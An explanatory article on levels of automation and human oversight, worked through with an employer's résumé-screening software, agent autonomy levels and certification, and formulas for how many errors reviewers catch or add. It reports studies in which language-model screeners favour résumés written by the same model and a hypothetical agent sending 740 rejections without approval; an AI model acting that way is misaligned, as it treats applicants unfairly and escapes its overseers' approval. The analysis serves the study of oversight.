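# Levels of Automation and the Reliability Required for High Autonomy

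## What is being automated, and what counts as reliable?

Levels of automation describe how people and machines divide a task, from a person doing all of it to a machine acting alone. The idea comes from human factors research, the study of how people work with equipment, and was developed around cockpits and control rooms. It now also applies to software that makes decisions about people. Much of the research concerns the argument that a machine should act alone on high-stakes decisions only if it is very reliable, because people who rarely have to step in become poor at noticing its mistakes. Testing that argument requires knowing what the machine is doing and what would count as a mistake.

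Suppose an employer receives 1,000 applications for a job, 200 from people who could do it well and 800 from people who could not. Nobody knows yet which are which. The employer buys screening software. The software could sort the applications, so that a recruiter still reads all of them but starts with the most promising. It could score each applicant, or recommend whom to interview. Or it could send out the rejections itself.

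All of these are automation. The US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) 2003 design standard for human factors defines automation as a device or system independently accomplishing a function that a human formerly carried out. "Formerly" is a little narrow, since many employers never had anyone score every application. A better definition would include any function that a person did or could do, even if the machine does only part of it.

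The four uses differ in autonomy, which Lee and Seppelt, in *Human Factors in Automation Design*, define as the degree to which automation acts without the operator's knowledge or a chance to intervene. They distinguish highlighting, which leaves all the information in place and lets people direct their own attention, from filtering, which forces people to attend to whatever the machine has judged relevant. Software that sorts applications is highlighting, and software that removes the low scorers is filtering. In practice, a sort can become a filter without anyone deciding that it should, as when a recruiter only ever reads the top 260 applications on the list. Autonomy is high once the machine's decision takes effect unless a person steps in, as with rejection emails that go out overnight. Researchers have graded the steps in between, most famously on a ten-level scale.

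### Counting the errors

Screening software can go wrong in two ways. A false rejection turns away a qualified applicant, and a false acceptance lets an unqualified one through. Say the employer's software passes 90% of qualified applicants and rejects 90% of unqualified ones. Then the 1,000 applications come out like this:

| | Passed | Rejected | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qualified | 180 | 20 | 200 |
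| Unqualified | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Total | 260 | 740 | 1,000 |

The software has made 900 correct decisions out of 1,000, so the vendor can truthfully call it 90% accurate. But 80 of the 260 people on the shortlist (31%) are unqualified, and 20 of the 740 people rejected (2.7%) are qualified, so the error rate in each group is far from the 10% that "90% accurate" suggests.

The gap comes from the mix of applicants. Write *b* for the share of applicants who are qualified (the base rate), *s* for the share of qualified people the software passes, and *c* for the share of unqualified people it rejects. Then

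accuracy = *b* × *s* + (1 − *b*) × *c*

With *b* at 0.2, performance on unqualified applicants counts four times as much as performance on qualified ones. Very different screeners can therefore end up with the same score:

| Screener | Qualified people rejected | Unqualified people passed | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The employer's software | 20 | 80 | 90% |
| A strict one | 100 | 0 | 90% |
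| A lenient one | 0 | 100 | 90% |
| One that rejects everybody | 200 | 0 | 80% |

The strict screener throws away half of the good applicants. The one in the last row is useless, and still gets 80%.

A change in the applicant pool can also ruin a shortlist, even if the software doesn't change. If the employer makes applying easier and only 50 of the next 1,000 applicants are qualified, the same software passes 45 of them along with 95 unqualified people. About two-thirds of the shortlist is now wrong, though accuracy is still 90%. In a 1997 paper on the use and misuse of automation, Parasuraman and Riley wrote that designers of alarms often ignored the base rate when they traded false alarms against missed events, so the alarms kept going off for nothing and people stopped paying attention to them. A recruiter whose shortlist is mostly unqualified people might well start ignoring the software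 too.

The two kinds of error also harm different people. The error cost is the harm a wrong decision does to anyone it affects. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, point out that a false rejection at the first stage permanently removes a qualified candidate, while a false acceptance uses up scarce interviewing time. The 80 false acceptances therefore mostly harm the employer. The 20 false rejections also harm the employer, but they do the most harm to the 20 rejected applicants, who had no part in choosing the software.

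Employers eventually notice false acceptances at interview, but they never see false rejections. An employer that judges its software by the people it interviews sees only 260 of the 1,000 decisions, and none of those is a false rejection. It could therefore use the strict screener for years and be very happy with it. Whether 20 errors of one kind and 80 of the other are tolerable depends on how much harm each kind does, which the error counts don't measure.

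### Accuracy, reliability and validity

The count above assumed that somebody knows who is qualified. A real employer doesn't, and in that situation accuracy, reliability and validity differ.

Accuracy is a result on a particular test. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the US standards institute's framework for managing AI risk, uses an international standard's definition of accuracy as how close results come to the true values, or to values accepted as true. The second half of that definition matters a lot in hiring. Suppose an employer tests its software on last year's applications and treats the recruiters' decisions from that year as the correct answers. A score of 90% then means that the software agrees with those recruiters nine times in ten. If they favoured two universities for no good reason, software that does the same will score higher.

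NIST defines reliability as performing as required, without failure, over a given period and under given conditions. For a screener, this means giving correct results dependably, over repeated use, on the applications it receives after testing. Psychologists who design tests use the word for something weaker, which is that the same person gets about the same score each time. A program that ranked applicants by the length of their surnames would be perfectly consistent, but it would not be reliable in the engineer's sense because it would not do what a screener is required to do.

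The surname program lacks validity, meaning that its score does not measure what it is meant to measure, which is how well the applicant would do the job. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman et al., 2026) treats any résumé screener, human or automated, as a measuring instrument that has to meet two conditions. Relevant qualifications must affect the outcome, and irrelevant attributes must not. A candidate with strictly more of the relevant qualifications should therefore rank higher, and two candidates with the same relevant qualifications should be treated as equals.

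*Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) measured both the validity and the consistency of LLM résumé screeners. Chen and Xiao invented six candidates for each of 17 occupations, 102 in all: two qualified, two borderline and two underqualified per occupation. They wrote up each candidate as a plain bulleted résumé and in four other forms: padded with redundant phrases, run together into paragraphs, smoothed to sound like AI-edited prose, and garbled like text that software has extracted from a badly laid-out file. An automatic check threw out any version that changed the underlying facts. The screeners scored each résumé separately, and Chen and Xiao compared the scores in pairs. Validity was the share of pairs in which the stronger candidate got the higher score. The flip rate, its measure of consistency, was the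 share of comparisons whose outcome changed when only the presentation did.

Llama-3.1-8B, the best large language model in the test, ranked the stronger candidate first 78% of the time, but 29.6% of its comparisons flipped when the presentation changed. Two keyword matchers were the most consistent of the ordinary screeners, flipping only 4% and 5% of their comparisons, but they picked the stronger candidate a little under half the time, about what chance would produce.

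There are several reasons to interpret these numbers cautiously. Chen and Xiao kept many of the job's key phrases word for word in every version, which made it easier for the keyword matchers to produce consistent results, and they warn against treating that stability as evidence in favour of keyword matching. Not every flip is an error, since some can correct a comparison that was wrong to begin with. With two candidates at each level, about a fifth of the pairs must have matched people of equal strength, where a trivial change in score is enough to alter the result. The models were also small and far behind the best ones of late 2026. Even so, one accuracy figure is not enough. Testing Llama on the bulleted résumés alone would not have revealed the flips, which is a good reason for NIST's advice to pair accuracy figures with test sets that represent the expected conditions of use.

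Repeating a test would not expose every fault, though. Xu and colleagues took 2,245 résumés that people had written before generative AI was common, had several language models produce their own versions, and asked the models to evaluate them. With the quality of the content controlled, most of the models preferred their own version to the human one. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the evaluator were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified people who submitted human-written résumés. The models were older ones such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, and the researchers could reduce the bias considerably, for example by instructing the model to ignore where a résumé came from. But running the screener twice and comparing the answers would be a poor way to find this bias, because it is systematic and would affect both runs.

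A preference like that could exist without changing the employer's 90% figure, so only a breakdown by group would reveal it. Suppose 160 of the 200 qualified applicants used the favoured chatbot and 40 wrote their own résumés. The software might wrongly reject 4 of the chatbot users and 16 of the others. The total is still 20, but a qualified person who wrote their own résumé now has a 40% chance of rejection, compared with 2.5% for one who used the chatbot.

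Equal treatment of groups doesn't establish validity either. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), an audit of publicly available AI systems that evaluate résumés, found that some had a limited ability to tell relevant from irrelevant experience. A system like that can look unbiased simply because its evaluations, like the results of a lottery, don't depend on qualifications.

### From dividing tasks to changing jobs

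If the employer knew how accurate its software and its recruiters were, it could give each part of the work to whichever does it better. This was long the standard advice for what engineers call function allocation. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air traffic control that included a list of what people and machines each do better. It put speed, strength and routine work under machines, and improvisation, judgement and reasoning from particular cases to general rules under people. The "Fitts list" became the best-known tool for function allocation.

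Some entries on the list are out of date, since software now does much of the reasoning that the report reserved for people. The more serious problem is the assumption that a machine can take over one part of a job without changing the rest. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) observed that designers of industrial plants who tried to eliminate the human operator still left that person with an arbitrary collection of tasks they could not work out how to automate, plus the new task of monitoring the machine. She thought the Fitts list was no longer sufficient, because it ignored how the person and the computer would work together and how the person would maintain their skills.

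Lee and Seppelt make the same point with later examples. When paper mills moved their operators from the plant floor into control rooms, the operators lost the vibrations, sounds and smells that many had relied on to monitor the process. Training for radar operators did not keep up with the way automation changed their job. On the exam the US Coast Guard used to certify them, 75% of the questions tested skills the new equipment had taken over, and few covered the skills it made more important, such as interpreting the traffic rules for a larger number of ships.

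Critics have drawn different lessons from this. In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra* (MABA-MABA stands for "men are better at, machines are better at"), Dekker and Woods proposed to stop refining the lists and ask instead how to make people and automation "get along together". Lee and Seppelt are milder, and think the list still gives some sound general guidance, such as leaving the big picture to people and the details to machines. That seems right, within limits. An employer needs to know whether software reads applications better than its recruiters do, and asking how the two can get along doesn't answer that. The original report was also less naive than its reputation, since it urged great caution about assuming that people could monitor complex automatic machines and take over when they broke down.

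The list leaves out the new work that automation creates. Once the software sends the rejections, the employer's recruiter no longer reads 1,000 applications, but somebody now has to choose the score below which the software rejects people, handle complaints from applicants, and find out whether the software is wrongly rejecting 20 qualified people or 60. The only way to find out is to read applications it has rejected, where 36 out of every 37 decisions are correct. Reading all 740 rejected applications would bring back about three-quarters of the work that the employer bought the software to avoid.

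## What are the levels of automation?

The ten-level scale began with underwater robots. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people on the surface control vehicles, mechanical arms and sensors under water. Divers were close to the greatest depth the human body could withstand, and nobody could yet build a robot that could work unsupervised, so engineers needed a way to describe the arrangements in between. In a later book, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan explained that the levels were a response to the idea, held by most people at the time, that a system was either automated or not.

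The original table ran to three pages. Most people know a condensed version with one line per level, which Sheridan published with two colleagues in 2000. Here it is in plain words, applied to the employer's rejections:

| Level | What the computer does | At the employer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Nothing | A recruiter reads every application and writes the rejections |
| 2 | Lists all the options | The screen shows "interview", "hold", "pass to another vacancy" and "reject" |
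| 3 | Narrows them to a few | The screen shows "hold" and "reject" |
| 4 | Suggests one | The screen shows "reject" |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | The email goes out when the recruiter clicks "approve" |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Rejections wait in a queue and go out at midnight |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports | Emails go out at once, and the recruiter gets a list |
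| 8 | Acts, and reports if asked | The recruiter can look up who was rejected |
| 9 | Acts, and reports if it decides to | The recruiter sees only the cases that the software flags |
| 10 | Decides and acts, ignoring the person | No recruiter sees the rejections |

Up to level 5, nothing happens to an applicant until the recruiter acts. High autonomy starts at level 6, where the software acts unless somebody objects. If the recruiter is off sick, the 740 applications marked for rejection stay in a queue at level 5, but at level 6 the software emails all 740 applicants. At level 7 the recruiter can no longer veto a decision but is still told about it afterwards. At level 8 the recruiter has to ask to be told, and at level 9 asking no longer helps.

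Only the operator loses these rights. Applicants have no veto at any level, and even level 1 doesn't require anyone to tell them anything.

The condensed version left out important details. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) went back to the 1978 table, which had separate columns for what the person and the computer do, with arrows between them. At level 6 the computer had to inform the person "in plenty of time to stop it", whereas the condensed version allows only "a restricted time to veto". If the rejection queue appears at 11 p.m. and empties at midnight, the recruiter has just under five seconds per application, which fits the condensed wording but hardly the original. The table's title also limited it to "a single elemental decisive step", and screening an application takes several steps.

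### Four stages, each with its own level

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to any level, from fully manual to fully automatic, so one system can have a different level at each stage. The paper proposes the model as a basis for deciding what to automate and how far, judging each choice mainly by its effect on human performance.

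Three tools that the employer might buy show how this works. A résumé parser extracts names, dates, employers and qualifications from an uploaded file and enters them in a database. A ranked shortlist scores the applicants and sorts them. An automatic rejection system picks the people to turn down and emails them. With 0 for manual, 1 for a low level of automation and 2 for a high one, they look roughly like this:

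| | Acquiring | Analysing | Deciding | Carrying out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Résumé parser | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ranked shortlist | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Automatic rejection | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

If the recruiter reads only the database, a parser that misreads a two-column layout can erase ten years of somebody's experience before anyone has made a decision. This can happen even though the parser decides nothing itself and seems the most harmless of the three. The shortlist gets a 1 for deciding because the order of names only mildly suggests whom to interview, as long as the recruiter reads the whole list.

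It also helps to rate deciding and carrying out separately. An employer could send all its rejections in bulk after a recruiter has chosen who gets them. That would rate 2 for carrying out and 0 for deciding, but to the applicant, the email would look the same as one from a fully automatic system.

Researchers later combined stages and levels into one ordering, the degree of automation, to compare experiments on very different machines. Other things being equal, a system has a higher degree of automation if it automates a stage to a higher level, automates a later stage, or does both. The employer's three tools are easy to rank this way because each tool's level is at least as high in every column of the table as that of the tool above it.

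Some systems can't be ranked against each other. Suppose one product automatically scores every job applicant and leaves the decision to the recruiter, which is a 2 for analysing and a 0 for deciding. In a second product, the recruiter rates the applicants and the software uses those ratings to propose several people to interview, which is a 0 for analysing and a 1 for deciding. The first product has the higher level, but the second works at a later stage, and the definition has no rule for which counts for more.

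Adding up the numbers wouldn't help either, because they only put levels in order. A 2 is not twice as much automation as a 1, and a 1 for analysing needn't equal a 1 for deciding. Ranking the two products would require knowing how much each level at each stage should count, and it is doubtful that anyone could measure that. Both vendors may well claim that their product is more automated.

### Levels for cars and for AI agents

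The best-known levels of automation are the ones for cars. SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines them in a standard usually known as J3016, which it first issued in 2014. The current edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), has six levels, numbered 0 to 5.

An AI agent is, roughly, software that uses an AI model to take actions, such as browsing websites or running code. The term still has no standard definition, as *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) notes. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposed levels for agents also, five in all, each named after the role of the agent's user, who may be a person or another agent.

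| Level | Driving (SAE J3016) | AI agents (Feng and colleagues) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | The person does all the driving | (none) |
| 1 | The car steers or controls its speed | Operator: the user plans and leads, and the agent helps |
| 2 | The car does both, and the person supervises | Collaborator: both plan and work, and the user can take over |
| 3 | The car drives in certain conditions, and the person takes over on request | Consultant: the agent plans and works, and the user advises |
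| 4 | The car drives in certain conditions and needs nobody to take over | Approver: the agent asks only when stuck or before consequential actions |
| 5 | The car drives anywhere a person could | Observer: the user can read logs and switch the agent off |

The levels of driving automation divide duties between the person and the car. Through level 2, the person is the driver, even with hands off the wheel and feet off the pedals, and must watch the road constantly. From level 3, the car drives. A person in a level 3 car may look away but must be ready to take over, while a level 4 car must handle problems itself, for instance by pulling over. According to SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), the main purpose of the latest revision was to clarify the difference between levels 3 and 4. The levels do not determine who is legally liable for a crash.

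Levels 4 and 5 differ only in where and when the car can drive. A level 4 feature works within its "operational design domain", meaning the conditions it was designed for, such as particular streets, speeds and weather. A shuttle that circles one car park and a taxi that covers a whole city can therefore both be level 4. One vehicle can also have several features at different levels, and SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Truck and Bus Automated Vehicle Systems* (2025) states that the level at any moment depends on which features are engaged.

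Sheridan and Verplank's scale doesn't cover operating conditions or who takes over when the machine can't handle a case, and an employer needs to specify both. For example, the employer could limit its screener to English-language applications for warehouse jobs and send all others to a recruiter. It would also have to decide what the screener does when it can't handle an application, the equivalent of a self-driving car pulling over. Leaving the application undecided is probably the safest option, as long as somebody then looks at it.

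Feng and colleagues' levels describe the user's role. Their example keeps the agent, its tools and the request the same at every level. The user wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. An operator does the research, and the agent suggests search terms and summarises reports on request. A collaborator edits the agent's plan and might do the data analysis themselves. A consultant can comment on the work or pause it, but may be unable to take it over directly. The agent contacts an approver when it needs a password or confirmation of the report's format. An observer just receives the report.

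The same software can run at all five levels, so Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. They also separate it from the agent's range of tools. An agent with only a calculator could run unattended all day, while one with many tools might ask for feedback at every turn.

The word "approver" suggests more control than the user has. At level 5 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, approval covers the one step in question, but at Feng and colleagues' level 4, an agent takes hundreds of steps and the user approves only a few. Suppose the employer asks an agent to fill a vacancy, and the recruiter lists beforehand the actions that require approval. If the recruiter lists "make a job offer" but forgets "reject an applicant", the agent can send 740 rejections without asking, and the recruiter is still officially the approver. Feng and colleagues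 include among their open questions how an agent can reliably know when to seek approval.

### Certifying an agent's level

Feng and colleagues also propose "autonomy certificates", which would set the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, tools and environment. The developer would submit a working agent to an outside body, such as a government agency or a non-profit evaluator, along with an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent behaves at a given level and no higher. The outside body would run its own private tests before issuing the certificate. The developer would need to renew the certificate after giving the agent a new tool or moving it to a new environment.

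To find an agent's level, they suggest an "assisted evaluation". Testers first run the agent on a set of tasks with no help. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it counts as level 5. If not, the testers repeat the tasks with a user who approves or rejects actions, then with one who also gives advice, and so on until the agent reaches that rate. The less help it needs, the higher its level. Classifying a level 1 agent takes five rounds, though testers can save time by starting from a guess at the level.

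The test fits badly with the idea that autonomy is a design decision, because it mostly measures how much help an agent needs. A capable agent told to check with the user often might still pass the first round alone and so count as level 5. A bad screener that rejects people without asking anybody would fail that round and could get a low level, although it acts entirely alone. A certificate meant to limit how far an agent acts alone should rank these two agents the other way round.

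The test makes more sense under Lassiter and Bent's definition of autonomy as an agent's capacity to operate without external guidance. Feng and colleagues describe their evaluation ideas as early, and a certifier could add a more direct test by giving the agent a task where it should stop and ask, making it easy to continue, and observing what it does.

### Do the scales measure the right thing?

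Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, proposes treating human control and automation as two separate axes rather than opposite ends of one. He thinks Sheridan and Verplank's levels and SAE's have led designers to believe that more automation must mean less human control. In his view, designers should usually aim for a lot of both control and automation. One of his examples is surgical robots, which let surgeons make more precise cuts in organs that are difficult to reach.

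He allows for exceptions. Airbags and pacemakers have to act faster than anyone could intervene, and pianists generally want to play without automation. Too much human or computer control can also be dangerous. The designers of the Boeing 737 MAX were so confident in its automatic flight control system that they left it out of the pilots' manual. To limit human control, aircraft have interlocks that stop pilots from engaging reverse thrust until a landing gear sensor shows that the plane is on the ground.

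Part of this is compatible with the four-stage model, which already allows software to do all of the analysis while a person makes every decision. Shneiderman replies that the stages still imply that full automation is the goal. That seems unfair to a paper about choosing which functions to automate and how far.

For any single rejection, though, there is a trade-off between automation and human control, because the email either waits for the recruiter or it doesn't. A recruiter who can adjust the criteria and watch the ranking change has a lot of control over the ranking but may have none over what happens to a particular applicant, whereas the surgeon controls every cut.

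Johnson and colleagues go further and doubt that the levels are in order. They question whether a computer that picks the options, when the person has no other way of knowing them, is really at a lower level than one that chooses among options everyone can see. At level 3, a screener might show the recruiter 20 names out of 1,000 and hide the rest, while at level 4 it might recommend one candidate but leave all 1,000 applications open for comparison. The level 3 screener arguably has more influence over who gets the job.

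They also point out that almost any machine is fully autonomous if the task is small enough. Some cars in a 2007 race for driverless vehicles could follow a road but couldn't handle traffic, so they were fully autonomous at following empty roads. By the same logic, the résumé parser is fully autonomous at parsing résumés.

Johnson and colleagues want designers to work out what the person and the machine need from each other instead of choosing a level of automation. They call this approach coactive design. For each step, the designer writes down what the person and the computer each do and what each depends on the other for. For example, someone who has to approve an action needs to know the reasoning behind it and how confident the computer is, while the computer needs the approval and any constraints on what it may do. Some of these dependencies are optional, like a colleague's warning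 about running late, but Johnson and colleagues think these often separate great teams from good ones.

For the employer, this exercise would identify needs that none of the levels cover. The recruiter needs to see the original résumé as well as the score, and the software needs updated criteria when the hiring manager drops a requirement. Shneiderman dislikes the thinking behind coactive design and insists that computers are not teammates or partners, but on either view the recruiter should be able to see why the software proposed a rejection and change it.

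### Should designers drop the levels?

In 2018 the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* ran a special issue on levels of automation. David Kaber, who had co-written a scale in 1999, opened it with a paper that noted several criticisms. According to EE World Online, these included that levels don't identify who is responsible for outcomes and don't address the right design question. Kaber wanted to repair the scales by adding detail. In *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, Kaber (2019) explains that designers need an account of people's performance, workload and awareness of the situation at each level, both in normal conditions and when something goes wrong. His example was a more detailed version of the SAE levels, in which a level 3 driver has more to do, including monitoring the surroundings.

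In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning would rather consider abandoning these ideas. They wrote that researchers had been refining them for 65 years and the predictions were still unreliable. Most of the supporting experiments had students do laboratory tasks, and the few that used professionals showed no clear pattern.

They also gave two examples from industry. Several airlines had written policies that defined levels of cockpit automation as a strict hierarchy, but dropped them after some experience. Pilots can use the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features in many combinations, which don't form such a hierarchy. At a 2014 workshop on automating oil and gas drilling, a speaker whose technical group had spent five or six meetings on the levels asked whether anyone there found them useful, and nobody did.

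The airline story counts against a single ladder more than against levels in general, since giving each feature its own level would describe a cockpit reasonably well. Jamieson and Skraaning anticipate this approach and warn that with enough separate scales, researchers end up describing each situation individually and lose the general predictions that were supposed to make levels useful to designers. That is a fair objection to Kaber's plan, which depends on prediction, but a much weaker one to using levels to describe a system that has already been designed.

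Other contributors took positions in between. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, argued that simplifying the degree of automation in some ways and elaborating it in others could answer some of Kaber's concerns. Mica Endsley, Kaber's co-author on the 1999 scale, kept levels as one variable in a broader model. Neelam Naikar objected that levels describe who does each task, but designers also need to know who could do it, so that people and machines can cover for each other. Sheridan doubted that dividing work between people and machines could ever become a science, and expected it would still depend mostly on experience, art, and trial and error. He had remarked in 2000 that people took the published levels more seriously than expected.

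Kaber later suggested that designers use several of the methods in turn, starting with levels to sketch which divisions of work are feasible, then using coactive design to fill in the details and prototypes to refine them. This seems sensible, and it relies much less on the levels than his original plan did.

### What a designer can learn from a level

Missy Cummings, another contributor, thought that levels were useful for classifying systems but not for designing them. Classification still helps employers, because a vendor's phrase like "AI-assisted screening" could describe almost any of the ten levels. If a contract specifies level 5 for rejections, the system may not send a rejection email until a recruiter approves it.

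At level 5, a recruiter may or may not read each application before approving its rejection. Spending one minute on each of the 740 proposed rejections would take more than twelve hours, but the recruiter could also press "approve all" without reading any. Feng and colleagues make a similar point about dangerous abilities, arguing that an agent that can earn its own money after one simple approval is about as risky as one that needs no approval.

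The level also doesn't depend on how often the software is wrong or how serious its mistakes are. Automatic invitations to interview and automatic rejections can both be level 7, although mistaken rejections do applicants far more harm. The employer could let the software send the invitations and keep the rejections at level 5, but to judge whether even that is wise, it would need to know the error rates and the consequences of the errors, and none of these scales includes either.

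## Why should more autonomy require more reliability?

Engineers linked autonomy to reliability well before the four-stage model. In the late 1980s McDaniel, who worked at a US Air Force laboratory, wrote in *Rules for Fighter Cockpit Automation* that the level of automation should depend above all on how reliable and how critical the automated function is. McDaniel was worried about the pilot's attention. A pilot who watches an automatic system continuously can take over in about a second, but one who is busy with something else needs several seconds to notice the failure, work out what has failed and decide what to do. An aircraft flying fast near the ground may not survive that long, so the pilot has to keep watching, and the automation frees none of their attention. McDaniel admitted that nobody had yet gathered the data to determine what level of automation each degree of reliability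 would permit.

Parasuraman and colleagues made a more general argument in their 2000 paper on the four stages. It goes roughly like this:

- The risk of a decision is the cost of an error multiplied by its probability.
- When a machine makes the decisions, the person overseeing it loses track of the situation, checks less and gets out of practice.
- Some conditions will always lead the machine to a wrong decision, however well its designers build it.
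- So if designers expect a person to step in when the machine fails, a high level of automation is probably unsuitable for costly decisions.

The definition of risk lets a designer compare frequent small errors with rare large ones. About 31% of the employer's interview invitations go to unqualified people. If each of those interviews wastes an hour, the risk is about 19 wasted minutes per invitation, which most employers could accept. Only 2.7% of the rejections are wrong, but each wrong rejection may keep a qualified person from getting a job.

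The argument depends mainly on the claim that people monitor reliable machines badly. A companion paper from the same year, *Designing automation for human use*, lists four aspects of human performance to consider: mental workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skill. Both papers rank these above reliability and the consequences of errors. The evidence for the claim about monitoring comes mostly from experiments, and Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that models of this kind describe how operators behave in complex real systems.

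The claim that the machine will always fail under some conditions is hard to deny, but the same is true of people, and it doesn't establish that the failures are frequent enough to matter. In this argument, the failures are dangerous because the plan for dealing with them relies on a person whom the automation has made worse at the job. The conclusion doesn't follow if nobody is relying on that person.

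### When is high autonomy acceptable?

Parasuraman and colleagues accept high automation in three situations. The first is low-risk decisions, because even a complete failure does little damage and people who had to make every small decision would have no time for the important ones. The second is an emergency in which a person could not react in time. For example, a nuclear reactor lowers its control rods without waiting for an operator when it detects certain serious faults. The third is risky decisions, where even full automation can be justified if the system never needs a person to intervene.

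A system without human rescue must cope with unforeseen faults as well as known ones, and Parasuraman and colleagues thought this was beyond most of the fault-management software of their time. McDaniel describes the precautions on the Space Shuttle, which was too unstable for pilots to fly by hand. Four flight computers ran at once, and the system ignored any one that disagreed with the other three. A different contractor, with different programmers, built a fifth computer as a backup, in the hope that it would not share their defects.

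The faults an employer fails to foresee would be more mundane. A university might rename a degree, or an update to the résumé parser might start dropping the dates of previous jobs. If no one is going to step in, the software itself would have to detect that something was wrong and stop sending rejections.

Sometimes it is easier to make an error less harmful than to make it less likely. In 2018 New Zealand's public accident insurer was planning software that could approve simple claims but not decline any, with staff handling the claims it couldn't approve. The software could still waste the insurer's money, but it could not wrongly turn away an injured person. Automating the employer's interview invitations but not its rejections would work the same way.

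When a machine makes a risky decision, Parasuraman and colleagues advise keeping the last stage, carrying out the decision, largely manual so that a person has one more chance to reconsider. At the employer, the software would choose whom to reject and the recruiter would send the emails.

This advice is a little awkward, because the person with the last chance to step in has also lost track of the situation. A recruiter sending 740 emails probably won't spot the 20 that are wrong. They might well notice if the software proposed rejecting all 1,000 applicants, though, and it is important to catch a fault that large before the emails go out.

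### How many errors are left after review?

The argument is easier to test with some numbers. Let *e* be the share of the machine's decisions that are wrong, and *d* the share of those errors that a reviewer catches and corrects. The reviewer misses the remaining 1 − *d*, so the share of decisions still wrong after review is

residual error = *e* × (1 − *d*)

Here are three arrangements, each making 1,000 decisions:

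| Machine's error rate | Share of errors caught | Errors before review | Errors after review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 90% | 100 | 10 |
| 2% | 30% | 20 | 14 |
| 2% | No review | 20 | 20 |

The machine with a 2% error rate makes a fifth as many errors as the one with a 10% error rate, but more errors get through (1.4% of decisions, compared with 1%) because its reviewer misses 70% of them instead of 10%.

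The catch rates in the table are invented, and the result depends on how steeply they fall. If the reviewer still caught more than half of the better machine's errors, fewer than 10 would remain, which is fewer than with the worse machine. So the argument holds only if, as machines improve, the share of errors people miss grows by a larger factor than the machine's error rate shrinks.

The formula also shows why it makes sense to demand more reliability even if reliable machines make people worse at catching errors. A machine with a 0.5% error rate and no reviewer leaves 5 errors in 1,000, fewer than any row of the table. The worst case is a machine that is good enough that people stop checking it properly but still makes too many mistakes to run without them.

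Both *e* and *d* are averages, and unforeseen faults tend to occur in clusters. A machine with a 2% error rate over the year might make almost all of its errors in one week after a bad update. A reviewer might find those errors easier to catch than scattered ones, as with the 1,000 rejections, or might miss them all for the same reason.

### Can review do net harm?

In the formula so far, a reviewer can only help. Real reviewers also change decisions that were right. Let *f* be the share of correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly overturns. Then

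residual error = *e* × (1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*) × *f*

Suppose the reviewer spoils 2% of the machine's correct decisions (*f* = 2%). With the 10% machine, that is 18 of the 900 correct decisions, which brings the total to 28 errors. With the 2% machine, it is about 20 of 980, which brings the total to about 34. The 2% machine makes only 20 errors on its own, so the reviewer removes 6 errors but adds about 20, a net increase of about 14.

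Rearranging the formula shows that review reduces the number of errors only if

*e* > *f* / (*d* + *f*)

A reviewer who catches 30% of a machine's errors and wrongly overturns 2% of its correct decisions reduces total errors only if the machine is wrong more than about 6% of the time. A reviewer who catches 90% of errors, with the same 2% rate of wrong overturns, still adds more errors than they remove if the machine's error rate is below about 2.2%. As machines improve, reviewers have to overturn very few correct decisions for their review to help.

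A more suspicious reviewer will usually catch more errors but also overturn more correct decisions. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat oversight as a signal detection problem, like deciding whether a faint blip on a radar screen is an aircraft. Someone who reports every blip will miss no aircraft but will raise many false alarms. To tell errors from correct decisions more accurately, a reviewer needs more information, time or skill.

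*Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) gives an extreme example. One language model answered questions, an AI reviewer accepted or rejected the answers, and the first model could then revise them. Models reviewing their own work caught the largest share of errors, but they also rejected 35% of the correct answers, and accuracy did not improve significantly. A reviewer from a different family of models caught fewer errors but produced the only significant gain in accuracy. It made 2.3 rejections for each useful repair, compared with 6.6 for self-review.

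Self-review wrongly rejected 18 correct answers. The first model repeated its correct answer in 15 of those cases and switched to a wrong one in the other three. Self-review would have done more damage if the first model had changed its answer every time. When a recruiter has the power to reverse a decision, there is no such protection against a mistaken rejection.

People's rates are harder to estimate, but *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports some for 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence. People who saw the model's suggestions adopted them 77% of the time when the model was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. As a rough guide, that makes *d* 39% and *f* 23%. In a yes-or-no task, reviewers with those rates would reduce errors only if the machine was wrong more than 37% of the time.

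The model was wrong on 76 of the 122 questions, so it was well past that point. But these weren't yes-or-no questions, and people who rejected a wrong suggestion found the right answer only 29% of the time. The simple formula assumes that anyone who notices an error also corrects it.

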